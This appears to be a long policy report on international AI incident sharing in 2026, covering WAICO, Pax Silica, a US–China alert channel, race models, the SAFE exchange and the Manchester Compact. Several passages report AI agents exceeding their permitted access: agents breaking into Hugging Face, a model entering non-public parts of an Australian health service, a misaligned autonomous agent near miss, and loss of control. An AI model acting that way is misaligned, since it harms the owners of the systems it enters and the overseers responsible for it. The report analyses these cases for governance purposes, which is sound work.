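WAICO has no announced role in handling AI incidents. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a regional communications body whose members include Russia and Kazakhstan, lists WAICO's main functions as aligning technical standards, making systems work together, and supporting open-source AI. Guo said the focus would be on practical cooperation and capacity-building in the Global South, which governments had asked for in the UN's consultation. He also spoke of China taking the lead in ratifying the agreement to get the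 organisation running, so it was probably not doing much yet.

The World AI Cooperation Organization could still become a place for incident reports. Tanner and colleagues summarise a discussion whose participants thought that China had so far built capacity abroad more by releasing open models than through diplomatic commitments. If officials in member countries adopt those models, they will see some of the failures first, and may naturally send reports to the organization in Shanghai. Western governments, as outsiders, might then never hear about failures in a Zambian bank or a Pakistani hospital.

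### Pax Silica and the overlap between the lists

The United States launched its own group, Pax Silica, in December 2025. Its members sign a non-binding declaration on securing the supply of computer chips, AI infrastructure and the minerals both require. Ten partners joined at its second summit on 25 and 26 June 2026, bringing the total to 24. The State Department then offered grants of $1 million to $50 million, starting with a pilot in Panama's ports to speed up shipments of chips and minerals.

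| | UN dialogue | WAICO | Pax Silica |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | General Assembly | China | United States |
| Size in 2026 | 163 delegations in July | 38 founding members by November | 24 signatories in June |
| Form | Annual meeting | Treaty organisation | Non-binding declaration |
| Main business | Discussion of AI governance | Standards, open-source AI, capacity-building | Supply chains for chips, AI and minerals |
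| Announced role in AI incidents | None | None | None |

The June newcomers to Pax Silica were Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, the European Union, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands and Panama. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement. Half of the newcomers are in Latin America, so the American group is not simply a club of rich allies. El Salvador's ambassador also co-chaired the UN dialogue, where Costa Rica made the proposal on incident reporting.

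WAICO's founders included Russia, Brazil, Pakistan and Indonesia. The Asset names most of the others, including Cuba, Ethiopia, Kenya, Oman, Serbia, South Africa and Venezuela. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* counts ten African countries among the 29 founders, and three more signed at the end of July. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise correctly said that WAICO had no Western members, but they also said it had few African ones.

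Kazakhstan joined both Pax Silica and WAICO within about three weeks. In *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative to Develop AI Infrastructure*, its government said that Pax Silica would help the country become more than a supplier of raw materials. Kazakhstan's president then went to Shanghai and praised China's leadership in creating WAICO. Kenya is a founding member of WAICO and belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes, which the United States helped to found.

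For now, the two groups look more like competing offers to the same countries than closed blocs. They do different things, so a government can join both without contradicting itself. But neither the United States nor China belongs to the other's group, and participants in the same discussion worried that the two groups together would make people see AI governance as a contest between two sides. Several Pax Silica signatories also wanted assurances that they would keep access to American frontier models after the June cut-off. If Washington or Beijing made such access conditional on joining only one group, the overlap in membership could quickly disappear.

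An incident pool would put more strain on countries with double membership than a supply-chain agreement does. American officials would hesitate to send working attack code to a government that also shares AI information with an organisation in Shanghai, and Chinese officials would have the same doubt about a government that shares such information with the United States. Double membership would help with incident counts and general lessons, since Kazakhstan or Kenya could pass a warning between groups that do not talk to each other.

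### Slow, political and short of engineers

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues at Chatham House, a London policy institute, set out the case against relying on the UN in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026). They argue that the UN generally can't overrule its members on technology and lacks the speed and technical capacity to keep up with AI, and that spending cuts are making this worse. Because members negotiate by consensus, they also risk agreeing only on what the least willing government will accept.

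The events of 2026 support the complaint about speed. The American cut-off of foreign users began and ended before the Geneva dialogue opened. The British near miss came three weeks after the dialogue closed, and governments will not meet there again until nine months after the incident. But WHO's main assembly also meets only once a year, and its staff follow up outbreaks in between. An AI body could do the same if it had permanent staff with the power to question governments. Agreeing on that power would be the slow part, since the UN took almost two years to get from the Global Digital Compact to the panel's first report.

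The UN's defenders mostly concede that clubs can move faster. Camelli and de Mooij of New York University, for example, write in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) that the OECD and the G7 can do so on technical standards. They think the UN's advantage is legitimacy, because only the UN can bring all governments together with the companies and the people whom AI affects. They argue that rules written by clubs would reflect the power of a few countries and firms. This is a good argument for having the UN decide what counts as an incident, but a less persuasive one for having it investigate incidents, since the legitimacy of an investigation depends more on getting the facts right.

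Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technology, gave a different reply in Geneva, saying that the dialogue was meant to connect national approaches rather than impose a single model from above. A participant quoted by Tanner and colleagues similarly thought that the UN could act like the conductor of an orchestra. Under this approach, national agencies would keep their own incident files while the UN maintained a common form and a list of contacts. That would cost little and require little trust, but it would not help a country with no agency to do the work.

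The charge of politicisation is harder to answer. The panel's co-chairs declined to make policy recommendations because they thought this would politicise its evidence. The panel's members, who include two Americans, two Chinese, a Russian and an Iranian, affirm broad agreement with the findings. But they speak only for themselves, so their agreement does not show what their governments would accept.

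Existing policies give some reason for hope. According to the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, a study presented in Geneva compared efforts to reduce AI risks in the United States, China, the European Union, India, Brazil, South Africa, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, and found that incident reporting was among the areas of convergence. But governments that each want reports from their own companies may still refuse to show them to one another. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise doubted that the UN would achieve much unless the United States and China cooperated on specific problems, such as how to respond to incidents involving downloadable models.

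The shortage of technical staff is the most serious objection. Britain committed £100 million over two years when it set up its AI institute in 2023, whereas the UN gave the dialogue no new money from its regular budget. According to the scientific panel, even most rich governments lack the technical staff to understand how fast AI is changing. A UN incident office could borrow engineers from national institutes, but most experienced engineers work in a few countries. Members would then ask whose engineers were reading their reports, which would make the staff shortage a political problem too.

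Wilkinson and colleagues expect rapid progress on global rules only after a crisis, as happened with nuclear safety after Chernobyl, and advise governments to draft agreements in advance so that they can adopt them quickly. Governments could use the May 2027 dialogue to agree on what an incident report should contain and which office in each country should receive it. The Chinese-led World Internet Conference report already proposes common reporting fields, a boundary between public and confidential information, specialist contact points in each country, and response deadlines.

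## The United States–China incident channel and the effect of exclusion on rivalry

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to warn each other directly about AI incidents. Neither is likely to join a pool that the other leads, so this channel may become the main official route for urgent warnings between the two countries with the most frontier developers. The agreement is also some early evidence on whether allied pools deepen rivalry with the states they leave out.

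### From Manhattan to Shenzhen

Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, proposed an AI incident alert system to China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York on 20 September. Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) reports that Bessent wanted each government to notify the other of incidents serious enough to count as national security events. The American side kept export controls on AI chips, which Beijing most wanted to discuss, out of the talks.

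A few days earlier, American and Chinese security experts had called for a hotline for incidents involving autonomous AI, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). They warned that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, Washington or Beijing might have only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked.

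Both governments confirmed the plan after President Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The Chinese list of outcomes, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), covers the channel in one sentence and includes a separate dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that the American text is almost identical but refers to "SI incidents", short for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. An official in Washington could take "SI" to mean only the most advanced models while one in Beijing reported on AI of every kind, though the difference may be cosmetic.

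In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that Trump had been reluctant in September to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. When the presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for more coordination on AI safety risks. China's account of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention the incident channel.

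Two days before that meeting, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent spoke of swift notification but gave no deadline in hours.

These gaps would matter in a real case. OpenAI has disclosed that in June 2026 one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal exercise. The company found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. American officials could reasonably decide that this was not a national security event for China and send nothing. Australia's government needed the warning, but the channel does not include it. It is also unclear whether the British near miss of July would qualify, since it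 did no harm but could have happened at a Chinese institute too.

The channel also differs from a pool because each government will decide what to send and neither will be able to search the other's files. Since the recipient is a rival, officials will write every message assuming that its intelligence services will read it. Leakage is therefore a smaller worry than in an allied pool, but the messages will probably be short.

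### The case for keeping it to two countries

*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson and Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation, made provisional recommendations for such a channel some months before the September agreement. It favoured a bilateral channel because the United States and China lead in frontier AI, and because two parties need less coordination and have fewer competing political agendas than a larger group. If an AI agent is attacking hospitals in both countries, the officials on duty should not have to wait for thirty governments to agree on the wording of an alert.

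The proposed channel would be voluntary and carry only technical facts about risks that both countries face, such as malfunctions, loss of control or theft of a model by criminals. The two governments would use other means to deal with deliberate attacks by each other's agencies. Karson and Koh suggest the State Department as the American host, with technical help from CAISI. In China, the foreign ministry and the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI, could play the same roles. Karson and Koh prefer civilian agencies because they consider military contacts especially likely to break down in a political dispute.

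The record of earlier hotlines supports that worry. Calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in 2001. China also left a separate defence telephone line unused during Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 and the dispute over a Chinese balloon in 2023. A call on that line requires 48 hours' notice, so the line would be nearly useless against a fast-moving AI agent even if China answered.

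A civilian host and a faster procedure would remove some of these obstacles, but not the political one. Chinese officials in 1999 presumably could have talked by phone, and they chose not to. If an American company's AI agent damaged a Chinese power grid and Washington called to say it was an accident, the call would resemble the one after the Belgrade bombing, which the United States also described as an accident but many people in China believed was deliberate.

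Regular use of an incident channel could help the United States and China prepare for a crisis. *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) discusses the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in 1987 and are often proposed as a model. Arms control agreements gave the centers' staff routine work by obliging each side to send notices of missile launches, inspections and other activities. Even after Russia suspended its participation in the New START treaty in 2023, it said it would continue to give notice of launches. No AI treaty obliges the United States and China to exchange anything routinely, but they could still send a monthly count of incidents or an agreed test message so that their staff know each other before a crisis.

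Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, argues that the two governments can set up a notification system before they trust each other, as long as they recognise that they share vulnerabilities. In Lim and Kok's *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026), Manoj Harjani of Singapore's S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies agrees that the system is easily achievable, but questions whether the two sides will use it effectively. The article also notes that the plan leaves out private companies, which usually discover incidents first.

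A dishonest government could also misuse the channel by launching a deliberate cyberattack, reporting it as a model malfunction, and asking the victim to stay calm. Karson and Koh would keep arguments about who was responsible out of the channel, but the recipient would still have to decide whether to believe the message. The recipient could partly check this by asking the sender to stop the agents at a stated time and seeing whether the attack ended. If it did, that would show that the sender controlled the agents, but not that the attack had begun by accident.

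The bilateral design suits emergencies best. Lessons about test design or faults in medical advice can wait a day or a week, so speed is no reason to withhold them from other governments. A two-country channel also has little legitimacy among other countries, which might hear of a danger only when Washington or Beijing chose to tell them. Karson and Koh leave room for more participants later. In the meantime, the United States and China could each promise to alert any third country whose systems an incident had reached.

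### How an allied pool might deepen rivalry

Imagine that the Five Eyes governments and Japan began to exchange AI incident reports in 2027. The security dilemma could then develop in four steps:

1. China is outside the pool and cannot read the reports, some of which concern Chinese models.
2. Chinese officials suspect that the safety reports also carry information about capabilities and weaknesses. A report of a fault in Kimi K3 could help a Japanese bank protect itself, but an intelligence agency could use it to break into a Chinese one.
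3. Beijing sets up a pool with its own partners and tells Chinese companies not to report faults abroad.
4. Both sides lose warnings. Each then takes the other's silence as a sign that it is hiding something, which strengthens the original suspicion.

The suspicion in the second step would be reasonable. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials have defended AI safety talks with China partly because the talks give Washington insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. A Chinese official who read that argument would have good reason to wonder what Americans wanted from an incident report.

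NATO is a precedent for the third step. The Soviet Union asked to join the alliance in 1954, and the Western governments refused. In May 1955, days after West Germany became a member, the Soviet Union and seven allies signed the Warsaw Pact and named West German rearmament as a reason. But Moscow already controlled most of those countries' armies, so the pact largely formalised an existing bloc.

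China also restricts the sharing of some similar reports abroad. Since 2021, its rules have required companies to tell the government about flaws in their software products within two days, and have barred people from sharing undisclosed flaws with foreign organisations other than the product's maker. No AI incident pool existed then, so the rules cannot be a response to one. They also reduce what members of an allied pool could lose in the fourth step, because members cannot lose warnings that China would never have sent.

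Other disputes are now doing more damage to relations. In June, Bessent said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). On 8 September, three US agencies accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to copy the abilities of American models by training on their outputs. China denied the accusation. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists new American limits on AI chips among the tests facing the two countries after Shenzhen. An incident pool that excluded China would add little to these disputes, but it could still matter if officials are looking for evidence of bad intent.

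The September agreement counts against a strong version of the claim. China had been excluded from the network of AI safety institutes for almost two years and had just founded an organisation of its own, yet it still agreed, at least on paper, to exchange warnings with the United States.

### Whether a secure pool could make talks easier

An allied pool might make its members more willing to talk to China. Allies that have compared their reports know which facts are already public, which could expose a hospital or a company, and which they could safely pass on. A small country acting alone might hesitate to raise a fault with Beijing, for fear of revealing more than it realised or annoying Washington. Its partners' advice and consent would reduce both risks.

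NATO took a similar view of its own role in 1967, when its members adopted the Harmel report, which held that military security and better relations with the Soviet bloc were complementary. West Germany signed a treaty with Moscow in 1970, and arms control talks followed. The alliance may have given West Germany the confidence to negotiate, but a new government had also taken office there in 1969 promising a different policy towards the East, so the order of events is weak evidence that the alliance helped.

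Originator control could cancel this advantage. If Britain discovered a dangerous fault and reported it to an allied pool, the United States would need British permission to pass the warning to China. Officials could ordinarily get permission in an hour or two, but that might be too slow if an agent were spreading through Chinese and American networks. An allied pool would help its members talk to rivals only if its rules let them send a minimal warning at once, without naming the source, and tell the originator afterwards.

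### What two models of a technology race imply

Economists and political scientists have used formal models to study a related question, whether competitors take more risks when they know more about each other. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model teams racing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has an ability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus safety wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

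Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. If *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster. The model's solution is an equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing its own level of safety.

Suppose two teams have *e* = 1 and μ = 1. If neither knows its own ability or the other's, both choose a safety level of μ/(2*e*), or 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50%. If both know both abilities, the leader can choose a safety level as high as its lead divided by *e*. If it were more cautious, the other team could overtake it and would gain by doing so. The risk is therefore 90% with abilities of 0.6 and 0.5, and 30% with abilities of 0.9 and 0.2.

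The average over all possible abilities depends on what the teams know, how hostile they are and how much ability matters.

| Two teams | Neither knows any ability | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 1, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| μ = 1, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| μ = 4, *e* = 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman emphasise that information raises the danger, and the risk is indeed lowest in the column for complete ignorance. But governments and companies already know a good deal about their own models, so the useful comparison for them is between knowing only their own ability and also knowing their rival's. On that comparison, sharing makes no difference to the risk in the first row, lowers it in the second and raises it in the third.

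*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, by Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager (2024), explains why the answer varies. In its model, a lead improves a competitor's chance of winning but doesn't guarantee victory, and a race is more decisive when a small lead greatly changes that chance. Competitors who learn that they are far apart have less reason to cut corners, because doing so would hardly change the result, while those who learn that they are close have more reason to. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager find that the second effect outweighs the first only when the race is decisive enough.

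By this reasoning, the United States and China should be careful about exchanging detailed capability results, since analysts see China as only slightly behind. The argument is weaker if several companies with similar models can share the market, because winning the race then matters less.

Both models concern what competitors know about each other's abilities, not what they know about incidents. Both sides can learn from an incident report that a shortcut is more dangerous than they thought. In the first example, with *e* = 1, μ = 1 and no known abilities, if the teams wrongly believed that taking no precautions would bring an 80% chance of disaster, when the true figure is 100%, they would choose a safety level of only 0.25, and the real risk would be 75%. A report that corrected their mistake would raise their safety level to 0.5 and lower the risk to 50%.

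Sharing a repair can have the opposite effect. If a repair truly reduced the danger of taking no precautions from 100% to 80%, both teams would again choose 0.25, and the risk would rise from 50% to 60%, because racing had become more attractive. A repair that reduced that danger to 30% would leave them much safer, even if they took no other precautions. Real companies also answer to customers, courts and regulators, so they are unlikely to relax their precautions as much as these teams do. Still, the example suggests that governments should share warnings quickly but not assume that every shared repair will make the race safer.

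One report often contains both kinds of knowledge. Developers who read an account of how 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face learn that such a break-in can happen, but a rival who reads it also learns what the agents can do. Officials could separate the two by reporting the missing safeguard and the damage, but not how quickly or skilfully the agents worked.

Neither model can show whether pools cause rivalry, because neither includes pools and the first takes enmity as given. According to the table, if exclusion raised *e* from 0.5 to 1 while μ stayed at 1 and each side knew only its own ability, the average risk would rise from 56% to 67%.

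### Which details could safely reach a rival

Ben Bucknall and colleagues name four dangers of technical cooperation between rivals in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* Such cooperation could advance dangerous AI capabilities everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, expose other national secrets, or give the rival an opportunity to do harm. They judge shared protocols, including common definitions of an AI incident, to be among the easier subjects for cooperation because these mostly record what both sides already know. Joint evaluations and shared infrastructure are harder. The four dangers also suggest limits on sharing incident reports.

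| Detail in the report | Main danger if a rival reads it | Could it cross? |
|---|---|---|
| What happened, when, and whether it is continuing | Embarrassment, and a hint of what the model can do | Yes, at once |
| Signs that help defenders recognise the agent | Others learn to hide the same signs | Yes, while the incident lasts |
| A mistake in the test setup, such as open internet access | Very little | Yes |
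| A cause in how the developer trained the model | The rival builds better models | Only in general terms |
| Working attack code or a jailbreak | The rival uses it | No |
| The layout of a damaged hospital or power network | The rival learns where to attack | No |

In the early 1960s, as Bucknall and colleagues recount, the United States under similar conditions gave the Soviet Union basic designs for the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The locks made Soviet weapons less likely to go off without orders, which benefited Americans too. The early locks were also simple enough to explain without revealing much about the bombs. An incident report could similarly explain how to isolate a test network without describing the model inside it.

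Repairs need more caution, because a rival could hide a backdoor in code it offered as a fix. Bucknall and colleagues discuss this danger for jointly developed verification tools and suggest building them in the open, with rewards for anyone who finds a flaw. For incidents, it would be simpler to describe the repair and let the recipient's engineers write the code.

An agreed form would also limit accidental disclosure. The Open Skies Treaty let countries photograph one another's territory from the air, but only with approved sensors of a fixed resolution, so each knew in advance how much the others would see. American and Chinese officials could likewise agree on a few fields to fill in for urgent alerts and require a separate decision before anyone sent more information.

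### Telling a cause from a symptom

Governments tend to exclude states they already distrust. If relations with China worsened after allies began pooling incident reports, the pool might have caused the decline, or an older rivalry might have led to both.

Timing is a first clue to whether exclusion caused a rival project, but it can mislead because the project may have been planned earlier. In 1992 China approved the programme that led to its current space station. American law has barred NASA from most cooperation with China only since 2011, so the ban did not start the programme. Anyone who blamed an incident pool for a Chinese counterpart would need to show that plans for the counterpart began, grew or became more secretive after the first news of the pool, including any leak.

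If Beijing banned Chinese laboratories from reporting model faults to members of the new pool but left their other foreign contacts alone, the pool would be a likely cause. A general decline in contacts in the same month as new chip controls would be much weaker evidence of the pool's effect, because the controls could also explain it.

Researchers could also compare countries inside and outside the pool. Suppose Chinese institutions sent ten warnings a year to future members and ten to a similar group of countries that stayed out. After the pool opened, annual warnings to members fell by six, to four, and warnings to the others fell by two, to eight. The pool might account for the extra drop of four. This works only if warnings to both groups would have changed by the same amount without the pool. Members would mostly be American allies, so a quarrel over Taiwan or chips could also reduce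 warnings to them.

Changes to the pool would help separate these explanations. The members could offer China sanitized reports or let its experts observe part of their work. If Chinese reporting then recovered while the other disputes continued, exclusion had probably mattered. No recovery would suggest that the rivalry had other causes, or that the offer was too small to change anyone's mind.

Archives may reveal what officials thought, as East German files did for NATO, but that could take decades. The bilateral channel could provide evidence much sooner if both governments recorded how many alerts they sent, how fast the other side replied and whether it asked useful questions. They would need to start before any allied pool opened to have a baseline for later figures.

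## Proposals that give different members different information

In a tiered arrangement, each group of members receives only some of the facts in an incident report, so governments don't have to choose between a small club and a pool where every member sees everything. The IAEA's nuclear systems already work this way, and several proposals from 2025 and 2026 include parts of a similar design for AI incidents.

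### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

On 27 July 2026, six days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, about two dozen organisations formed the Open Secure AI Alliance on Nvidia's initiative. A week later, contributors from Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Red Hat and other members published a draft plan for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). According to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), organisations would report AI security incidents and near misses to the exchange in confidence. The exchange would notify those affected, look for recurring failures, and publish tests, detection rules and advice where appropriate.

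Under the draft, customers, the exchange and the public would each get a different account of the same incident. If an AI agent at a bank opened customer records it should not have been able to reach, the bank would have 72 hours to tell customers of a credible exposure, four business days to report to the exchange and 30 days to publish a preliminary report, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The bank could leave details out of the public version for security, legal or investigative reasons.

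Jacob Krell, a cybersecurity specialist at Suzu Labs quoted in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026), expects near misses to be the most valuable reports. Successful break-ins make the news, but nobody publishes accounts of agents that probed a boundary and failed.

The alliance grew to more than 120 members within days, but SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined. Without them, the exchange would receive reports mainly from victims and from companies that use AI. Hugging Face could describe what the agents did on its servers, but only OpenAI could examine why they did it.

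SAFE would also reverse the usual order of tiers, with companies at the centre and governments taking part only as "non-controlling observers". An official in Ottawa or Nairobi might therefore learn less than an analyst at a member company. Governments could copy its deadlines and its separate versions for different readers, but would still need their own way to exchange reports.

The plan has not advanced far. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation*, reported on 2 September that the alliance had moved to the foundation, which should make it less dependent on Nvidia. After the move, the alliance's page *AI security has to be built in the open* still presented SAFE as a request for comments.

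### Confidential reports and public lessons

Gabriel Accascina, a former United Nations development official who holds a commercial pilot's licence, criticised the draft in *Safe for Whom?* on CircleID. Accascina once flew into restricted airspace in California after another radio call drowned out part of a controller's instruction to remain clear, which Accascina heard as a clearance to enter. Accascina reported the mistake to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which SAFE's drafters also cite as a model. NASA runs that system and has no power to punish pilots, and Accascina received limited immunity from the aviation regulator for reporting promptly.

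SAFE has no public institution playing NASA's role. Accascina wants bodies such as the OECD and the UN to help define incidents, design the reporting forms and distribute the lessons, but without a veto or access to confidential reports. These bodies should start before the pilot phase, because by its end the founders will have settled the categories and built trust among themselves.

Accascina uses ICANN, the private organisation that coordinates internet names and addresses, as a precedent. ICANN grew out of a 1998 US government plan, and the United States gave up its oversight role only in 2016, after years of complaints from other countries. Accascina thinks it was a mistake to assume that international legitimacy could come later, but doesn't object to industry leadership.

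The internet kept working throughout that dispute, but countries had little choice about using the common address system. A government that distrusts an incident exchange can withhold its reports, so legitimacy probably matters more for incident reports than it did for internet addresses.

Accascina proposes keeping reports confidential and making their lessons public. Any exception should be narrow, documented, open to review and limited in time. The company whose system failed could correct errors and point out risks, but it would not be the only judge of whether publication was safe. For example, a report on Accascina's own flight could omit the pilot's name, the date and the place, and readers would still learn that a second radio call can make "remain clear" sound like permission.

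A reader, Justin Philip Flores, replied that pilots file reports because they get immunity for it, which lawmakers are unlikely to offer AI companies after the summer's incidents. Flores added that controllers can see a stray aircraft on radar, but nobody outside an AI company can watch its models that way. Accascina called this a very good point and answered that SAFE would at least provide a common record. A common record is only a modest benefit if companies can leave out their worst failures. A legal duty to report would help more, and lawmakers could combine it with a promise not to use the report itself as evidence in court.

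### Coalitions and the Manchester Compact

The Athens Roundtable, a yearly conference on AI and the law, met in London in December 2025. A closed session brought together 36 experts from 12 countries, including people from the OECD, AI safety institutes and frontier companies. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* lists recommendations that had notable support there but not consensus. One is for governments to coordinate their positions before major meetings, through coalitions of like-minded states that include middle powers and Global South governments.

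Such a coalition would exist to bargain, not to exchange reports, and could influence the rules of a tiered pool while they are still in draft. Canada, Brazil and Kenya, for instance, could demand that every member receive urgent warnings and that developers fix reported faults by a deadline, and they would have more influence asking jointly than if each asked alone.

Participants in the session also favoured trusted intermediaries that collect sensitive reports from companies and governments and pass them on in anonymous or combined form. Cybersecurity has had such intermediaries for years. Anonymity would be harder to achieve for frontier AI, because if only one model can do what a report describes, removing the developer's name does little to hide its identity.

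On 30 November 2026 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety for the G20, a forum of 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union. The Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026) gives the summit's dates as 27 and 28 November 2027. The G20 includes China, India, Brazil and the United States, so the compact would have far more varied members than any allied pool.

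The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails: human control over AI, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and AI that does good. Under the openness guardrail, developers would tell governments and the public what they know and report incidents quickly. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) transcribes the prime minister's further suggestion that independent experts might work inside the laboratories, where they could notice failures that people outside the company never learn about.

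The announcement does not specify which governments would see a developer's report, or whether the first to receive it would have to warn the others. AISI could settle both questions in the proposed standards it is due to publish before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. If it does not, the compact might leave twenty governments each holding a file of reports that the others cannot read.

*Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in September that Burnham was presenting Britain as an honest broker. A global AI deal also has support in the Global South. Outlook India's *Modi Calls For Global AI Compact And Human-Centred Tech At G20* reports that India's prime minister had already asked the G20 for a compact based on human oversight, safety by design and transparency.

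Even so, most countries are not in the G20, and the host can exclude a member from a summit. President Trump said in November 2025 that he would not invite South Africa to the 2026 summit. The compact may also be voluntary, like the text in the G20 Research Group's *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), which deals with productivity and jobs. Britain will put international agreement ahead of a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), so it may urge others to adopt a reporting duty that it has not yet imposed at home.

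### Eight criteria for alerting other countries

None of these proposals gives an official a way to decide at two in the morning whether to wake colleagues abroad. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, designed a flow chart for that decision. The official works through eight criteria in order:

1. **Cause.** Did AI contribute to the incident, and how confident is the official of that?
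2. **Scope.** Do existing rules exclude it, as they often do for military systems?
3. **Immediate danger.** Did a model help someone towards a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone steal model weights, or did the developer lose control?
4. **Pattern.** Does it share a root cause with other recent incidents? If so, the official assesses them together.
5. **Harm.** Has recognised harm occurred, and is it severe or catastrophic, the top two of five levels?
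6. **Spread.** Does containing the incident require several countries to work together?
7. **Permanence.** Will irreversible damage in one country affect others?
8. **Near miss.** Has a narrow escape revealed a way of failing that other systems or countries share?

The official then escalates the incident, sends an alert about it or discards it. Escalation means countries need to coordinate a response, while an alert means they should share information or offer help. The official escalates any incident that meets the third criterion, even if nobody has been harmed, and any incident that involves severe harm and needs cross-border containment.

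Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten cases. Five resulted in escalation, two in an alert and three in a discard. The fourth criterion was useful for Grok, a chatbot that produced about 6,700 non-consensual deepfake images an hour at its peak. A single image might rate only level 2 or 3, but millions together could reach level 4 or 5. The scale worked less well for psychological harm, because its descriptions of severity don't cover distress or emotional dependence. One of the discarded cases was an alleged plot involving the poison ricin, so the criteria may be too strict for some near misses.

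The criteria determine whether other countries need to know, but not which ones. A pool could use the same answers to choose the recipients:

| What the incident threatens | Who would hear | What they would receive |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons help, stolen weights or loss of control | Every government | A short warning at once |
| Spread that other countries must help contain | Those countries | The details they need in order to act |
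| Lasting damage beyond the first country | The countries it could affect | Advice on protecting people |
| A fault that other systems may share | Anyone who runs or tests such systems | The technical cause |

The table doesn't include alliance membership. The British near miss of July 2026 would probably have become an alert, as a case involving a misaligned autonomous agent did in the trial. The technical cause would then have gone to every institute running similar tests, including Chinese ones. An allied pool might have sent the cause to a member that tests no models and left out a Chinese institute that tests many.

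Officials can apply the criteria only to incidents they hear about. Under California's law, the theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The developer sees the theft but usually doesn't see what the thieves do afterwards. Gomez and Machado warn in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that by the time someone confirms the harm, it may be too late to intervene.

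### One theft under three arrangements

Imagine that criminals steal the weights of an unreleased American frontier model, which is good at breaking into computer systems. The following details are assumptions:

- The company notices the same evening and tells US officials, although the law does not yet require it to.
- Within hours, investigators trace copies to rented servers in Canada, Brazil, Kenya and China.
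- The files total 2 terabytes, so over a connection of 1 gigabit per second each new copy takes about four and a half hours.
- The allied pool consists of the Five Eyes countries and Japan. The universal body has every government as a member and sends all of them the same reports.
- The tiered arrangement also has every government as a member, but matches the details to the threat.
- The United States shares as much as each arrangement allows. After the cut-off of June 2026, this is a generous assumption.

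| | Allied pool | Universal body | Tiered arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hours | Six governments receive the full file | Every government learns that the model is stolen and what it can do | Every government gets that warning, and those with a copy on their territory also get its location |
| First days | Members protect their networks and Canada shuts down its server | All governments can warn their banks and hospitals, but most don't know where the copies are | Canada, Brazil and Kenya can shut down their servers |
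| First months | Members learn how the thieves got in | Everyone receives general lessons | Governments with frontier developers learn how the thieves got in, and the rest get a sanitized version after the repair |

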